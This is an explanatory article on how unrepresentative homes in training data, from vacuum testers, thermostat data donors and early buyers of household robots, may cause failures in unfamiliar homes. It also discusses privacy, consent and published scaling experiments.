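Camera-equipped vacuums learn to recognise shoes, cables and pet mess from labelled photographs taken near floor level. iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, gathered its photographs with "development robots", which carried extra hardware and software for recording. Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, wrote in the company's *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development* that all the images in active use for training came from paid collectors, employees and laboratories, and none from customers. According to Insider's *Roomba Says Sensitive Pics Leaked Online*, a contractor labelled the data from the test robots, noting for example whether a robot had got around a coffee table.

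Angle was responding to a leak. iRobot had shared over two million images with the labelling company Scale AI, according to beSpacific's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, which extracts a 2022 MIT Technology Review investigation. Workers in Venezuela had posted at least 15 of them in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. Metro's *Intimate photos taken by robot vacuum cleaners leaked online* reports that the posted images were screenshots from recordings made in 2020 by development versions of the Roomba j7.

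MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that iRobot found some of its testers through Betabound, a website for people who like trying new products. They filled in a profile, applied for a test and, if iRobot chose them, signed several agreements. One project, which began in December 2022, specifically recruited German testers. Testers said they received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for running the robot several times a week over several weeks, and then had to return it.

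Such volunteers are often more comfortable with technology than the average consumer. One of the testers was a software company engineer who had tried more than 50 products, and another worked in IT for a bank and ran his own servers at home. Comfort with technology tends to go with income, age and type of housing, which affect what is on people's floors. Recruiting this way would probably miss many older people, poorer households and anyone uneasy about cameras. Employees' homes don't fill those gaps well, since the employees all work for a technology company and many probably live near its offices.

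The test rules also affected what the robots recorded. iRobot's *Global Test Agreement for Development Robots* (2019) told testers to remove from view anyone or anything they did not want recorded. It also said the company did not intentionally collect religious images, health information or data from children under 13. A bright green sticker on the robot warned that it was recording video.

These rules protected people, but they probably also made the floors tidier. A parent who takes a toddler out of the room may pick up the toys too. Someone who hides an oxygen tube because it reveals an illness removes a thin, soft obstacle that is hard to detect. Nobody has published a measurement of how much testers tidied, but obstacle recognition matters most in homes where nobody has cleared the floor.

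### From testers to customers

Customers could supply images from a wider range of homes. Angle wrote that owners of the Roomba j7 could submit images for training, although iRobot was not yet using them. iRobot's *What is Obstacle Image Review opt-in?* describes a feature that customers have to switch on and that works only once the robot has a customised map of the home. The robot photographs obstacles it detects and shows the photos to the owner in an app. iRobot can view only the images that owners contribute to its database, and its servers delete the others after 30 days.

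The feature reveals false alarms better than misses. If the robot avoids a harmless shadow, the owner can see the photograph and tell it to clean there next time, but if it fails to detect a sock and sucks it up, there is no photograph to review. Tesla's upload triggers have a similar weakness.

iRobot has since changed hands. On 23 January 2026 it emerged from bankruptcy wholly owned by Picea, the Chinese company that already manufactured most of its robots and had lent it money, as iRobot (2026) announced. A new American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, became responsible for protecting US consumers' data, with a board of US citizens and its own data security officer. The company says these and other controls separate its foreign ownership from consumer data in the United States and elsewhere.

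The announcement doesn't mention the images that trained the robots. Angle had firmly distinguished customers from paid testers, so it is unclear whether "consumer data" includes photographs of testers' homes. This also matters for future training, because Picea has made more than 20 million robot vacuums, including many for other companies. Strict separation would stop Picea from pooling images across brands, which is good for privacy but could leave each brand with a narrower sample of homes.

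### Ecovacs and other makers

The Chinese company Ecovacs began with a broader collection. Bao and Lv (2020) explain in *Ecovacs Robotics* that the company's engineers could find no public dataset showing the right objects from floor level, so they worked with institutions around the world to photograph homes in different seasons and at different times of day. The engineers deleted near-identical images and changed the hue of others to imitate floors and mats of different colours. Bao and Lv don't give the number of homes or explain how the institutions chose them, so the collection could still have over-represented certain households.

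Ecovacs also tests new products in volunteers' homes. Its *New Product Testing Program and Privacy Protection Statement* tells applicants that answering optional questions about their habits and their attitude to smart appliances may improve their chances of being selected. This favours people who are happy to tell a company about themselves. Applicants must also agree to have their data stored in China. The company promises to delete data about minors immediately and data from the test after a year. Once the test data is deleted, Ecovacs can't replay images from an old test home to check whether a later update has made the robot worse there.

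Ecovacs' *Can Robot Vacuum Cameras Be Hacked?* (2023) says the company collects images for research from customers only if they ask for support or join its product improvement plan. Support requests should be especially useful because they come from homes where something went wrong. But they leave out owners who put up with a fault or return the robot to the shop.

Ecovacs robots also photograph objects they can't identify and ask the owner for permission to share the images, according to *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE. If Ecovacs' own AI can't identify the object either, employees look at it. This is a good way to collect objects the model is unsure about, but it doesn't help if the model confidently mistakes a pale cable for a stripe in the rug, because the robot then won't ask to share the image.

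Other makers' policies also limit what they can learn from customers. Anker's *User Experience Improvement Program* (2025), which covers its eufy products, collects data only from owners who switch on data sharing in the app. Dreame (2024) states that its robot deletes obstacle photographs after recognising the objects and neither stores nor uploads them. This is strong privacy protection, but it means Dreame can't use those photographs to find out which homes its robot handles badly.

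### Failures in unusual homes

Ecovacs' *Why does the AIVI function sometimes fail to recognize objects?* (2020) warned that dim light significantly affects the robot's object recognition. It added that unusual surroundings or oddly shaped objects can lower the recognition rate, and in a few homes might prevent the robot from recognising anything at all. The company's advice included turning on the lights and using virtual walls to keep the robot out of certain areas.

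The maker describes distribution shift here but doesn't say that the training data caused it. Missing examples may explain the problem in unusual homes, but that is an inference. The inference is weaker for dim light, because Ecovacs did collect images at night and the cause may instead be a cheap camera that records too little detail. The virtual walls also affect later data, because a robot kept out of a difficult room takes no pictures there.

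Shoes were the most common category in Bao and Lv's labelled data, and the model recognised them with higher accuracy. More examples may have helped, but shoes are also bigger and easier to see than wires. Retraining the detector on fewer examples of shoes would separate the two explanations.

A vacuum can also fail by avoiding too much of the floor. *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, by an independent reviewer, notes that a robot should give pet waste plenty of room, but would leave large areas uncleaned if it treated less troublesome obstacles the same way. Complaints are a poor guide to this kind of error, because owners who would notice a smeared carpet at once may never notice that the robot has been avoiding a dark patch of rug for months.

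The right response to an image can depend on whether the home has pets. Dreame's policy says owners must select a pet setting for more accurate recognition of pet faeces. Suppose, with invented figures, that faeces are ten times as likely as a harmless object to produce a particular image of a brown lump. If the odds of faeces before seeing the image are 1 to 10 in a home with a dog, the chance afterwards is 50%. If they are 1 to 1,000 in a home without pets, the chance is only about 1%. A model trained mostly on data from homes without pets could therefore underestimate the risk in a home with a dog, and the setting supplies information that the image doesn't contain.

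No independent test has linked a robot vacuum's failure to the homes missing from its training data. A reviewer can put a sock and a cable in front of several robots and see which ones avoid them, but the result depends on each robot's camera, software and height as well as its training data. A better test would run the same robot in two groups of homes, one recruited in the maker's usual way and one chosen at random, with the same objects on the floor. A difference between the groups would show that the homes mattered, but to show that the training data was responsible, the maker would also have to retrain the model with images from the randomly chosen homes.

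### Household objects around the world

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) measured how household differences affect general image-recognition systems. The study tested five commercial systems, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a sixth trained on public data. The test photographs showed 117 kinds of household item in 264 homes across 54 countries, and came from Dollar Street, a project that documents everyday life at different incomes. An answer counted as correct if human judges thought any of the system's top five labels matched.

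All six systems did worse on items from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500, after adjusting for local prices. Average accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Every system labeled soap photographed in a Nepalese home as "food". The labels for soap in a richer British home included "soap dispenser".

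DeVries and colleagues looked for the cause in three popular image collections, which had too few scenes from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. The collections also began with English search terms, and the same words in Hindi bring up different pictures. Missing training data is therefore a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't retrain any system with a better mix, so the link is inferred. Some of the gap also comes from Dollar Street's labels, which sometimes name an object by its use. A pot that keeps food cool can be labelled "refrigerator", and a system that answers "pot" is then marked wrong.

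The tests date from February 2019, and newer systems are far more capable. A follow-up, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), compared how objects differ in appearance between poorer and richer homes. Floors differed most in texture, angle of view and pattern, and sofas in colour, texture and whether other objects were in the picture. Changing the hue of training images, as Ecovacs did, can imitate a red floor but not a floor of packed earth or broken tiles.

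A household living on $50 a month is unlikely to own a robot vacuum, so the largest gap in the 2019 study affects few of today's customers. The differences between middle-income and rich homes matter more, particularly for a company like Ecovacs, which was selling in over 60 countries by 2020. Mislabeling an object is also less serious for a vacuum than for a photo album. A vacuum that mistakes soap for cheese still acts correctly if it drives around the soap. Such mistakes matter more for household robots that handle objects.

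### Thermostats and donated data

The Canadian thermostat maker ecobee runs a programme called Donate Your Data, in which owners agree to share anonymised readings with researchers. The readings, recorded every five minutes, include the indoor temperature, the owner's settings and how long the heating and cooling ran. Owners can also add details about the home, such as its size and age.

At that rate, one home produces about 105,000 readings a year, and a thousand homes produce more than 100 million. But all of those readings come from the same thousand homes, so another month of them does little to help a model predict how quickly an unfamiliar house loses heat.

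Only people who own a compatible thermostat can donate data. These thermostats are designed mainly for central heating and cooling, which rules out many homes with window air conditioners or electric baseboard heaters. Tenants often can't replace their thermostats. Donors are therefore likely to be wealthier than average and to live in newer, larger homes. Researchers can check this against the US Energy Information Administration's Residential Energy Consumption Survey, which samples homes across the country. Home size, age and region are easy to compare, but income is harder unless donors report it.

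A simple model of a heated house shows how such a bias could affect control. If T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and h the rate at which the heating would warm the house if no heat escaped, then

dT/dt = h − (T − T_out)/τ

where τ is a time constant that is larger in a well-insulated house. Suppose that it is 0°C outside, that h is 2°C per hour, and that the thermostat has to warm the house from 17°C to 20°C by 7 a.m. The two houses below are invented and differ only in how fast they lose heat.

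| | Well-insulated house | Draughty house |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant τ | 40 hours | 15 hours |
| Time needed to reach 20°C | 1.95 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Temperature at 7 a.m. if heating starts at 5:03 | 20.0°C | 18.6°C |

A model trained only on well-insulated houses would start the heating at 5:03 in both houses, so the people in the draughty one would get up in the cold.

At 7 a.m. the thermostat records that the house has reached only 18.6°C. After a few mornings it can estimate τ for that house and start heating earlier, without anyone labelling data. Biased training data should therefore do the most harm in the first days after installation, or in a product that never adapts to the home. This example shows only how data from donors' homes could bias a model, not that donor selection has caused poor control in any thermostat on sale.

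Survey weights can correct part of the bias when researchers use donated data to predict performance across the country. This is the same idea as importance weighting, with the true shares taken from a national survey. But researchers can weight only by characteristics that both the donors and the survey report. Suppose old houses make up 10% of donors' homes and 40% of all homes, and a fifth of the donors' old houses are draughty. Without weights, researchers would predict that 2% of homes would be cold in the morning. Weighting by the age of the house raises the prediction to 8%.

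The real figure could be much higher, because an owner who buys a smart thermostat for an old house may also have insulated the loft. If 60% of old houses nationally are draughty, 24% of all homes would be cold, three times the weighted estimate. Researchers could find this out only by measuring heat loss in old houses whose owners had not volunteered.

### Consent and better samples

Stricter consent rules can make a sample less representative. iRobot's testers signed for themselves, yet the robot recorded everyone in the home. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an American privacy group, objected in MIT Technology Review that this leaves one person to consent for all the others. Asking every adult would be fairer, but it could leave far fewer shared flats and large families in the data. If each adult independently had a 50% chance of agreeing, half of single-adult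 homes would take part, but only 6% of homes with four adults would.

Clearer information could also change who volunteers. The tester agreements that MIT Technology Review saw did not explain that people would look at the images and label them. One tester had missed the part about sharing video with a third party and said it "would've given me pause". A maker that explains the process properly should expect more refusals, and the people who refuse may live differently from those who accept. That is a reason to recruit more widely rather than keep the forms vague, because vague forms leave people unaware of what they are agreeing to.

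Privacy law can also affect which countries' homes appear in the training data. The EU's data protection law restricts transfers of personal data abroad, while Cahn noted that Americans have no equivalent protection. If a company finds American homes easier to record as a result, its training data will include more of them. The company could keep European homes in the data without weakening their residents' rights by storing and labelling the images within Europe.

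Payment alone doesn't solve the problem. iRobot paid its testers, but it recruited them through a website for gadget enthusiasts, so most other households never saw the offer. A maker could instead draw addresses at random, lend each household a robot and pay enough to make the trouble worthwhile. It could offer more to groups that often refuse, and ask those who still decline a few questions about their floors, pets and children. Their answers would at least show what kinds of home were missing.

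A maker can also learn about failures without seeing inside the home. Bao and Lv explain that wires can tangle in a vacuum's brush and trap the robot. If the brush jams where the camera had detected no obstacle, the robot has probably missed one, and it could send the maker a count of such events without any photographs. Some owners who refuse to share pictures might agree to that. The maker couldn't tell from the counts what the robot ran over, but could learn which models fail most often on thick carpet or in dark rooms, and so where to look for paid volunteers next.

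## Household robots: how many homes the training data must cover

A robot vacuum can usually drive around an object it can't identify, but a household robot with arms has to pick the object up, often in a room it has never seen. Companies are starting to sell such robots for laundry, dishes and tidying. Several experiments have tested how many homes the training data must cover, and they show that a robot trained in too few places fails in new ones. There is much less evidence on whether the first buyers' homes provide good training data.

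### Robots on sale and in testing

Few of these robots had reached homes by early December 2026.

| Robot | Maker | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, a humanoid | 1X | $20,000, or $499 a month | On sale, first US homes expected at the end of 2026 |
| Isaac 1, on wheels | Weave | $7,999, or $449 a month | Pre-orders open, first deliveries planned for autumn 2026 |
| Isaac 0, fixed in place | Weave | $3,999 plus $49 a month, or $249 a month | Shipping, number sold not disclosed |
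| A3 | Nori | $1,688 | Second batch of 100 planned for autumn 2026 |
| Memo, on wheels | Sunday | Test programme | In 20 homes |

The NEO figures come from Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026), and the Isaac 1 prices come from PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). 爱范儿's *54000 元，买一个会叠衣服的机器人，值吗？* (2026) describes Isaac 0, which folds clothes that the owner brings to its table. Ghoshal's *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (2026) covers the A3, and 周's *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (2026) covers Memo's test.

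It is unclear whether any customer had received a NEO or an Isaac 1 by early December. In late October, Компьютерра (2026) reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* that NEO was on sale but that a person in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it.

### Recording housework

Remote operation is one way to collect training data. An operator moves the robot's arms from elsewhere while the robot records its camera footage and the operator's movements. The maker can use these recordings for imitation learning. According to Sacra's *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation*, 1X trains on both remotely operated sessions and sessions in which the robot worked alone. When Weave's robots get stuck, they call for help, and a remote expert may take over for 5 to 10 seconds. Like a driver's corrections, these interventions give examples of how to recover from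 the model's own mistakes.

But this data comes only from people who will pay for an unfinished robot and let a stranger see into their home. It also accumulates slowly. Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) describes a deadlock in which a company needs data from many deployed robots to make them capable, but can't deploy many until they are capable.

Sunday avoids this by recording people instead. Its collectors do housework wearing a glove with the same shape and sensors as Memo's hand, and software edits the recordings to look as if the robot had made them. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that Sunday has collected about 10 million episodes from more than 500 homes. According to humanoid.guide, Sunday has sent gloves to more than 2,000 paid collectors. Each glove costs roughly $200, so 2,000 of them cost about as much as 20 NEOs.

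Sunday calls the gloves the most efficient way to sample "the true distribution of how people actually live". They record things a laboratory wouldn't contain, such as a cat on the kitchen counter. But people who accept paid work filming their own chores aren't a random sample, and neither were the gadget enthusiasts who tested iRobot's vacuums. The software also fails to convert about one recording in ten, and it may fail more often in some homes than in others.

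Other companies take their own equipment into homes. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops models for robots, recorded its robots in about 100 home environments. Figure, which makes humanoids, is filming people in housing owned by the property company Brookfield, according to Sacra. Brookfield has 100,000 units, but Figure may not have filmed them all, and homes with the same landlord may have similar kitchens. Sunday tested an early version of Memo's software in Airbnb rentals, which probably contain fewer belongings than most family homes.

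### What another place is worth

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) directly measured how much variety in the training data helps. They studied two tasks in detail. In one, a robot arm picks up a capped drinks bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forward on a mouse pad.

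People used a hand-held gripper to demonstrate each task 120 times in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. The places were everyday settings and may not all have been separate homes. The researchers trained networks on data from between one and 32 of the places, using different fractions of the demonstrations. They then ran each network 40 times across eight new places, with objects it had never seen. Testers awarded up to three points for each step of the task, and the score is the share of the maximum points earned.

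The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law. For the mouse task, the published scores fit

1 − score ≈ 1.26 × n^(−0.68)

where n is the number of places, each with its own object. Every doubling of n therefore cuts the shortfall by about 38%. On this basis Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 99% would take 1,191 places. That is a long way to extrapolate from 32 places and six data points. The formula also assumes that the shortfall can shrink to nothing. If the gripper itself dropped the mouse often enough to cost 2% of the points, no number of places would be enough.

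The same experiments make it possible to compare two ways of adding the same amount of data. Suppose a team has about 900 demonstrations from 16 places and can collect 900 more, either in the same 16 places or in 16 new ones.

| Task and test | 16 places, about 900 demonstrations | Same 16 places, demonstrations doubled | 32 places, same number of demonstrations in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, new place and new object | 77% | 76% | 92% |
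| Mouse, new place and new object | 84% | 79% | 93% |
| Bottle, new place, familiar object | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Mouse, new place, familiar object | 73% | 74% | 85% |

Doubling the demonstrations changed the score by between −5 and +2 points, which could easily be chance. Doubling the places raised it by 9 to 15 points for the same number of demonstrations. The last two rows come from a separate experiment that used one object everywhere, so new places helped even without new objects. (Scores are comparable only within a row, because the researchers tested the rows at different times.)

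More demonstrations help at first. With 16 places and four objects in each, scores stopped improving at about 800 demonstrations, although the team had collected more than 6,400. Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 demonstrations in each place for tasks of this difficulty. To test their approach, four people spent an afternoon recording two new tasks in 32 places. Networks trained on these recordings folded a towel in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged a charger in 90%.

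These are simple versions of household tasks. The towel was already folded several times and lay nearly straight on a table, so the robot had to make only one more fold. As late as December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots.

The averages also don't show how results differed between places. The bottle task succeeded in 85% of attempts overall, but in only two of five attempts at one of the eight test places. Five attempts are too few to be sure that this place was harder. But a household cares about the success rate in its own kitchen, which an average over many kitchens may not predict well.

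The recording equipment introduced selection bias. The hand-held gripper uses visible features to track its position, so tracking fails in dark areas and in front of blank walls. The team lost at most 2% of its demonstrations when it recorded 32 objects in one place, but lost 11% of the bottle demonstrations and 13% of the mouse demonstrations when it recorded in 32 places. The missing recordings probably came mostly from dim or bare rooms. The researchers advise adding objects or textured surfaces to such rooms and keeping anything else that moves out of view. This gives cleaner data, but the data then includes few plain white tables and no moving pets.

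### New homes compared with familiar ones

Lin and colleagues trained a separate network for each task. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied a single model that does many household jobs, *π0.5*, and varied the number of places in its training data. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 to control a wheeled robot with two arms. The model first chooses a step, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it.

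The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 places. Each version saw the same number of different examples, so the versions with more places had fewer examples from each. They tested every version in mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from the training data, on four tasks: putting dishes in the sink, putting items in a drawer, putting clothes in a laundry basket and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of places.

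They also trained a control version on recordings from the test rooms. The version trained on 104 other places did about as well in those rooms. But each comparison rests on about ten trials per task, so it could have missed a modest disadvantage from training elsewhere.

The experiment does not show that a hundred homes are enough by themselves. In π0.5's first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework, including web images, laboratory robots and arms fixed to surfaces. When the researchers left these sources out, performance fell sharply, even for a version trained in the test rooms. The data from fixed arms also came from a wide range of homes, so even the version with wheeled-robot data from three places was also trained on data from many other homes. A company without such data would probably need more places than the experiment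 suggests.

As the training data covered more places, the robot improved more quickly at fetching new examples of familiar kinds of object than at fetching kinds it had never seen. Web images helped particularly with the unfamiliar kinds. A company can therefore use web images to teach a robot to recognize objects, and reserve its visits to homes for teaching the robot to handle them.

Finally, the team tested the robots in three real homes and concluded that performance in the mock rooms was a good predictor of performance there. Three homes is a small sample, but the result is encouraging because the robots had to work with other people's furniture and drawers.

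### From 14% to 99% on laundry

Sunday published a larger test of folding in *ACT-2 Preview* (July 2026). The company pretrains its model on the glove recordings, then trains it on a small amount of data from robots on the company's own premises. The researchers repeated the second stage with different amounts of pretraining and tested each model 50 times in familiar settings and 50 times in new ones.

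| Share of the glove data used | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, a model that almost always worked on Sunday's premises failed six times out of seven elsewhere. Tests in the company's own rooms would not have revealed this. Together with the earlier experiments, this result makes the link between narrow training data and failure in new places *documented*. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because a robot that fails in 5% of new settings would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 50 tests.

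Another of Sunday's results suggests that repetition may matter. When the company pretrained on a uniformly chosen eighth of its data, success was 44%, compared with 54% for a quarter, 64% for half and 99% for all of it. (These figures are lower than those in the table for the same amounts of data, so the tests must have differed.) If Sunday drew the episodes at random, an eighth of 10 million would still leave about 2,500 for each of 500 homes, so success fell by more than half even though nearly every home would have stayed in the data.

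This may be because episodes from one home differ a great deal. Over several months, a family washes different clothes in different light and leaves them in different heaps. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, repeated one task with one object in each place. More recordings from the same home therefore add little if they repeat an action, but they add more if they capture the household's ordinary life over time.

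Training on half of the data, selected for quality, also raised the success rate from 64% to 92%. But a quality filter may select for well-lit rooms and confident movements, in which case it would remove the homes that are already scarce in the data.

### When new homes differ from the sampled ones

All these curves measure performance in places that the researchers chose in much the same way as the training places. A company can use them to estimate how many homes its training data must cover, but only if its next customers live as its previous ones did.

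An invented example shows how large the difference could be. A company trains its robot in the homes of 1,000 early buyers, of which 990 are large, tidy houses and 10 are small, cluttered flats. The example assumes that the shortfall in each kind of home follows the formula from the mouse task, and that recordings from one kind don't help at all with the other.

| Training homes | Small flats among them | Shortfall in large houses | Shortfall in small flats | Average if both kinds are equally common |
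|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.2% | 26% | 14% |
| 2,000, in the same proportions | 20 | 0.7% | 16% | 8.6% |
| 1,100, all the new ones small flats | 110 | 1.2% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

If the company tested the first version in new homes from the same group of buyers, it would measure an average shortfall of 1.4%. In a population with equal numbers of both kinds of home, the shortfall would be ten times as large. Adding 100 flats to the training data would help more than adding 1,000 homes in the old proportions.

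π0.5 learned from laboratory robots and web images, so it would surely learn something about small flats from large houses. The assumption that the two share nothing is therefore too pessimistic. The true penalty depends on how much carries over, which a company could measure by training only on large houses and testing in small flats. None of the experiments here did this.

Importance weights can't add kitchens to the ten in the first row, and some features may be missing from the data entirely. A robot that has worked only in spacious bedrooms has always been able to stand beside the bed. In Sunday's tests, Memo folded from the left, the right or the foot of a bed. Where a bed touches two walls and a wardrobe blocks another side, it might have only one of those positions. Drawers in a new house may also be shallow and slide easily, while a robot in an older house has to pull hard on a drawer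 that sticks.

Tidiness affects the robot's task as well as the background. A robot has less to do when someone has already put the clean clothes neatly in a basket. If early buyers tidy rooms for their expensive robot, as testers of camera-equipped vacuums probably did, their recordings will show fewer heaps of clothes than less patient owners leave.

Other differences between homes are closer to concept shift. One family hangs its shirts and another folds them, and different families keep their mugs in different cupboards. A robot can't learn the right cupboard for a new home from a thousand other homes, so it has to ask or be shown. Sunday reports that its pretrained model could learn a new way of folding from a single demonstration. The company tested this with only four techniques and one unfamiliar garment, so the evidence is limited, but a robot that learns this way would depend less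 on training data that covers every household's habits.

### Who the first buyers are

Little is known about the people who have ordered these robots, and no published survey compares their homes with other homes. The best clue is price. NEO costs as much as a car, and its subscription comes to almost $6,000 a year. The buyers, like ecobee's data donors, are probably wealthier than average and live in larger homes. We can only guess whether their homes are also newer or tidier.

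A lower price may change the bias instead of removing it. Ghoshal describes the $1,688 A3 as a robot users can customise and teach, and warns that it may not suit everyone. Its buyers may be less wealthy than NEO's but much more interested in technology. Memo's 20 test households came from a waiting list, so they too had sought out a robot.

A robot cleaning service could reach people who wouldn't buy a robot. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that offers cleaning by humanoid robots, so its customers don't have to buy a machine or learn to use it. They must still live in the area it serves and be willing to pay for cleaning, and any cleaner, robot or human, is in a home only on the days when people book.

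Gaps in the training data don't matter much while the robots stay in the kind of household that supplied it. The shift would come when prices fall and other kinds of households buy them. By then a company might have years of recordings from its first customers and excellent test results in their homes. Returns could make the imbalance worse, since a household where the robot often fails is more likely to send it back and stop supplying data.

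No one has yet shown a link between training robots on data from early buyers' homes and failures in other homes. Too few robots are in use for anyone to have observed one.

### Trials in real homes

Sunday itself ran the largest published trial. In July the company reported 785 attempts to fold a garment in unfamiliar rooms, and 778 of them (99.1%) succeeded without help. A fold took a little over two minutes on average. The success rate was 100% for shorts and 94.7% for blouses, though only 19 attempts involved blouses.

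Sunday fixed its grading rules in advance, had a second person review each grade and published every video, which is more open than most companies' demonstrations. Outsiders can check the grading, but not how the company chose the homes. Sunday published results by garment, bed position and sheet colour, but not by home. The test also left out socks and underwear, which most people would expect a laundry robot to handle. humanoid.guide points out that Sunday evaluated and reported the results itself.

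In the autumn, Memo worked in the 20 test homes for several weeks without further training. According to 周, it carried out 121 folding sessions with 1,860 garments, needed no remote operation 99.8% of the time and had no hardware failures. Sunday calls this the largest deployment of its kind.

The 99.8% is a share of working time and July's 99.1% is a share of garments, so they aren't comparable. At July's folding speed, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is nearly nine minutes, which is very little. With an average intervention of just under three minutes, operators would have stepped in at least three times. But an intervention is meant to let the robot continue, so the 99.8% includes any time it spent folding garments badly on its own.

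Twenty homes are also too few to reveal uncommon problems. If 5% of homes had a feature the robot couldn't handle, a random sample of 20 would include none of them 36% of the time. Similarly, 121 sessions without a hardware failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.4% per session. At that rate, a family that did its laundry once a week would average slightly more than one breakdown a year.

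Small error rates also add up over a job. At a 99.1% success rate per garment, about one 15-garment load in eight would contain at least one failure. Sunday's demonstration of clearing a table into a dishwasher took 68 interactions with objects. If each succeeded 99% of the time and the robot couldn't recover from a mistake, it would finish the job only about half the time.

Independent evidence is scarce. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (August 2026), which summarises a Business Insider article, noted that the robots had not yet been proven reliable in real homes, that some took several minutes per garment and that they could fail on unfamiliar clothes. Earlier laundry machines are also a reason for caution. The Japanese company behind the $16,000 Laundroid filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate never delivered the folding machine it had shown at trade fairs.

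There appear to have been no reports in 2025 or 2026 of a general-purpose household robot being recalled or injuring someone in a customer's home. This is weak evidence of their safety, because few are in use and their first tasks, such as folding laundry, carry little risk. The roboticist Ayanna Howard observed in the same article that a robot that drops a garment usually damages nothing, and folding lets the robot stay in one place while people bring it the clothes.

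Dishes will be a harder test. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands for NEO that can sense touch and control their grip, but argues that the robot still lacks reliable autonomy for everyday chores. A robot that has mostly handled sturdy modern tumblers may grip an old, thin wine glass too hard and break it, and the broken glass would be the household's only sign that the training data did not cover its kitchen.
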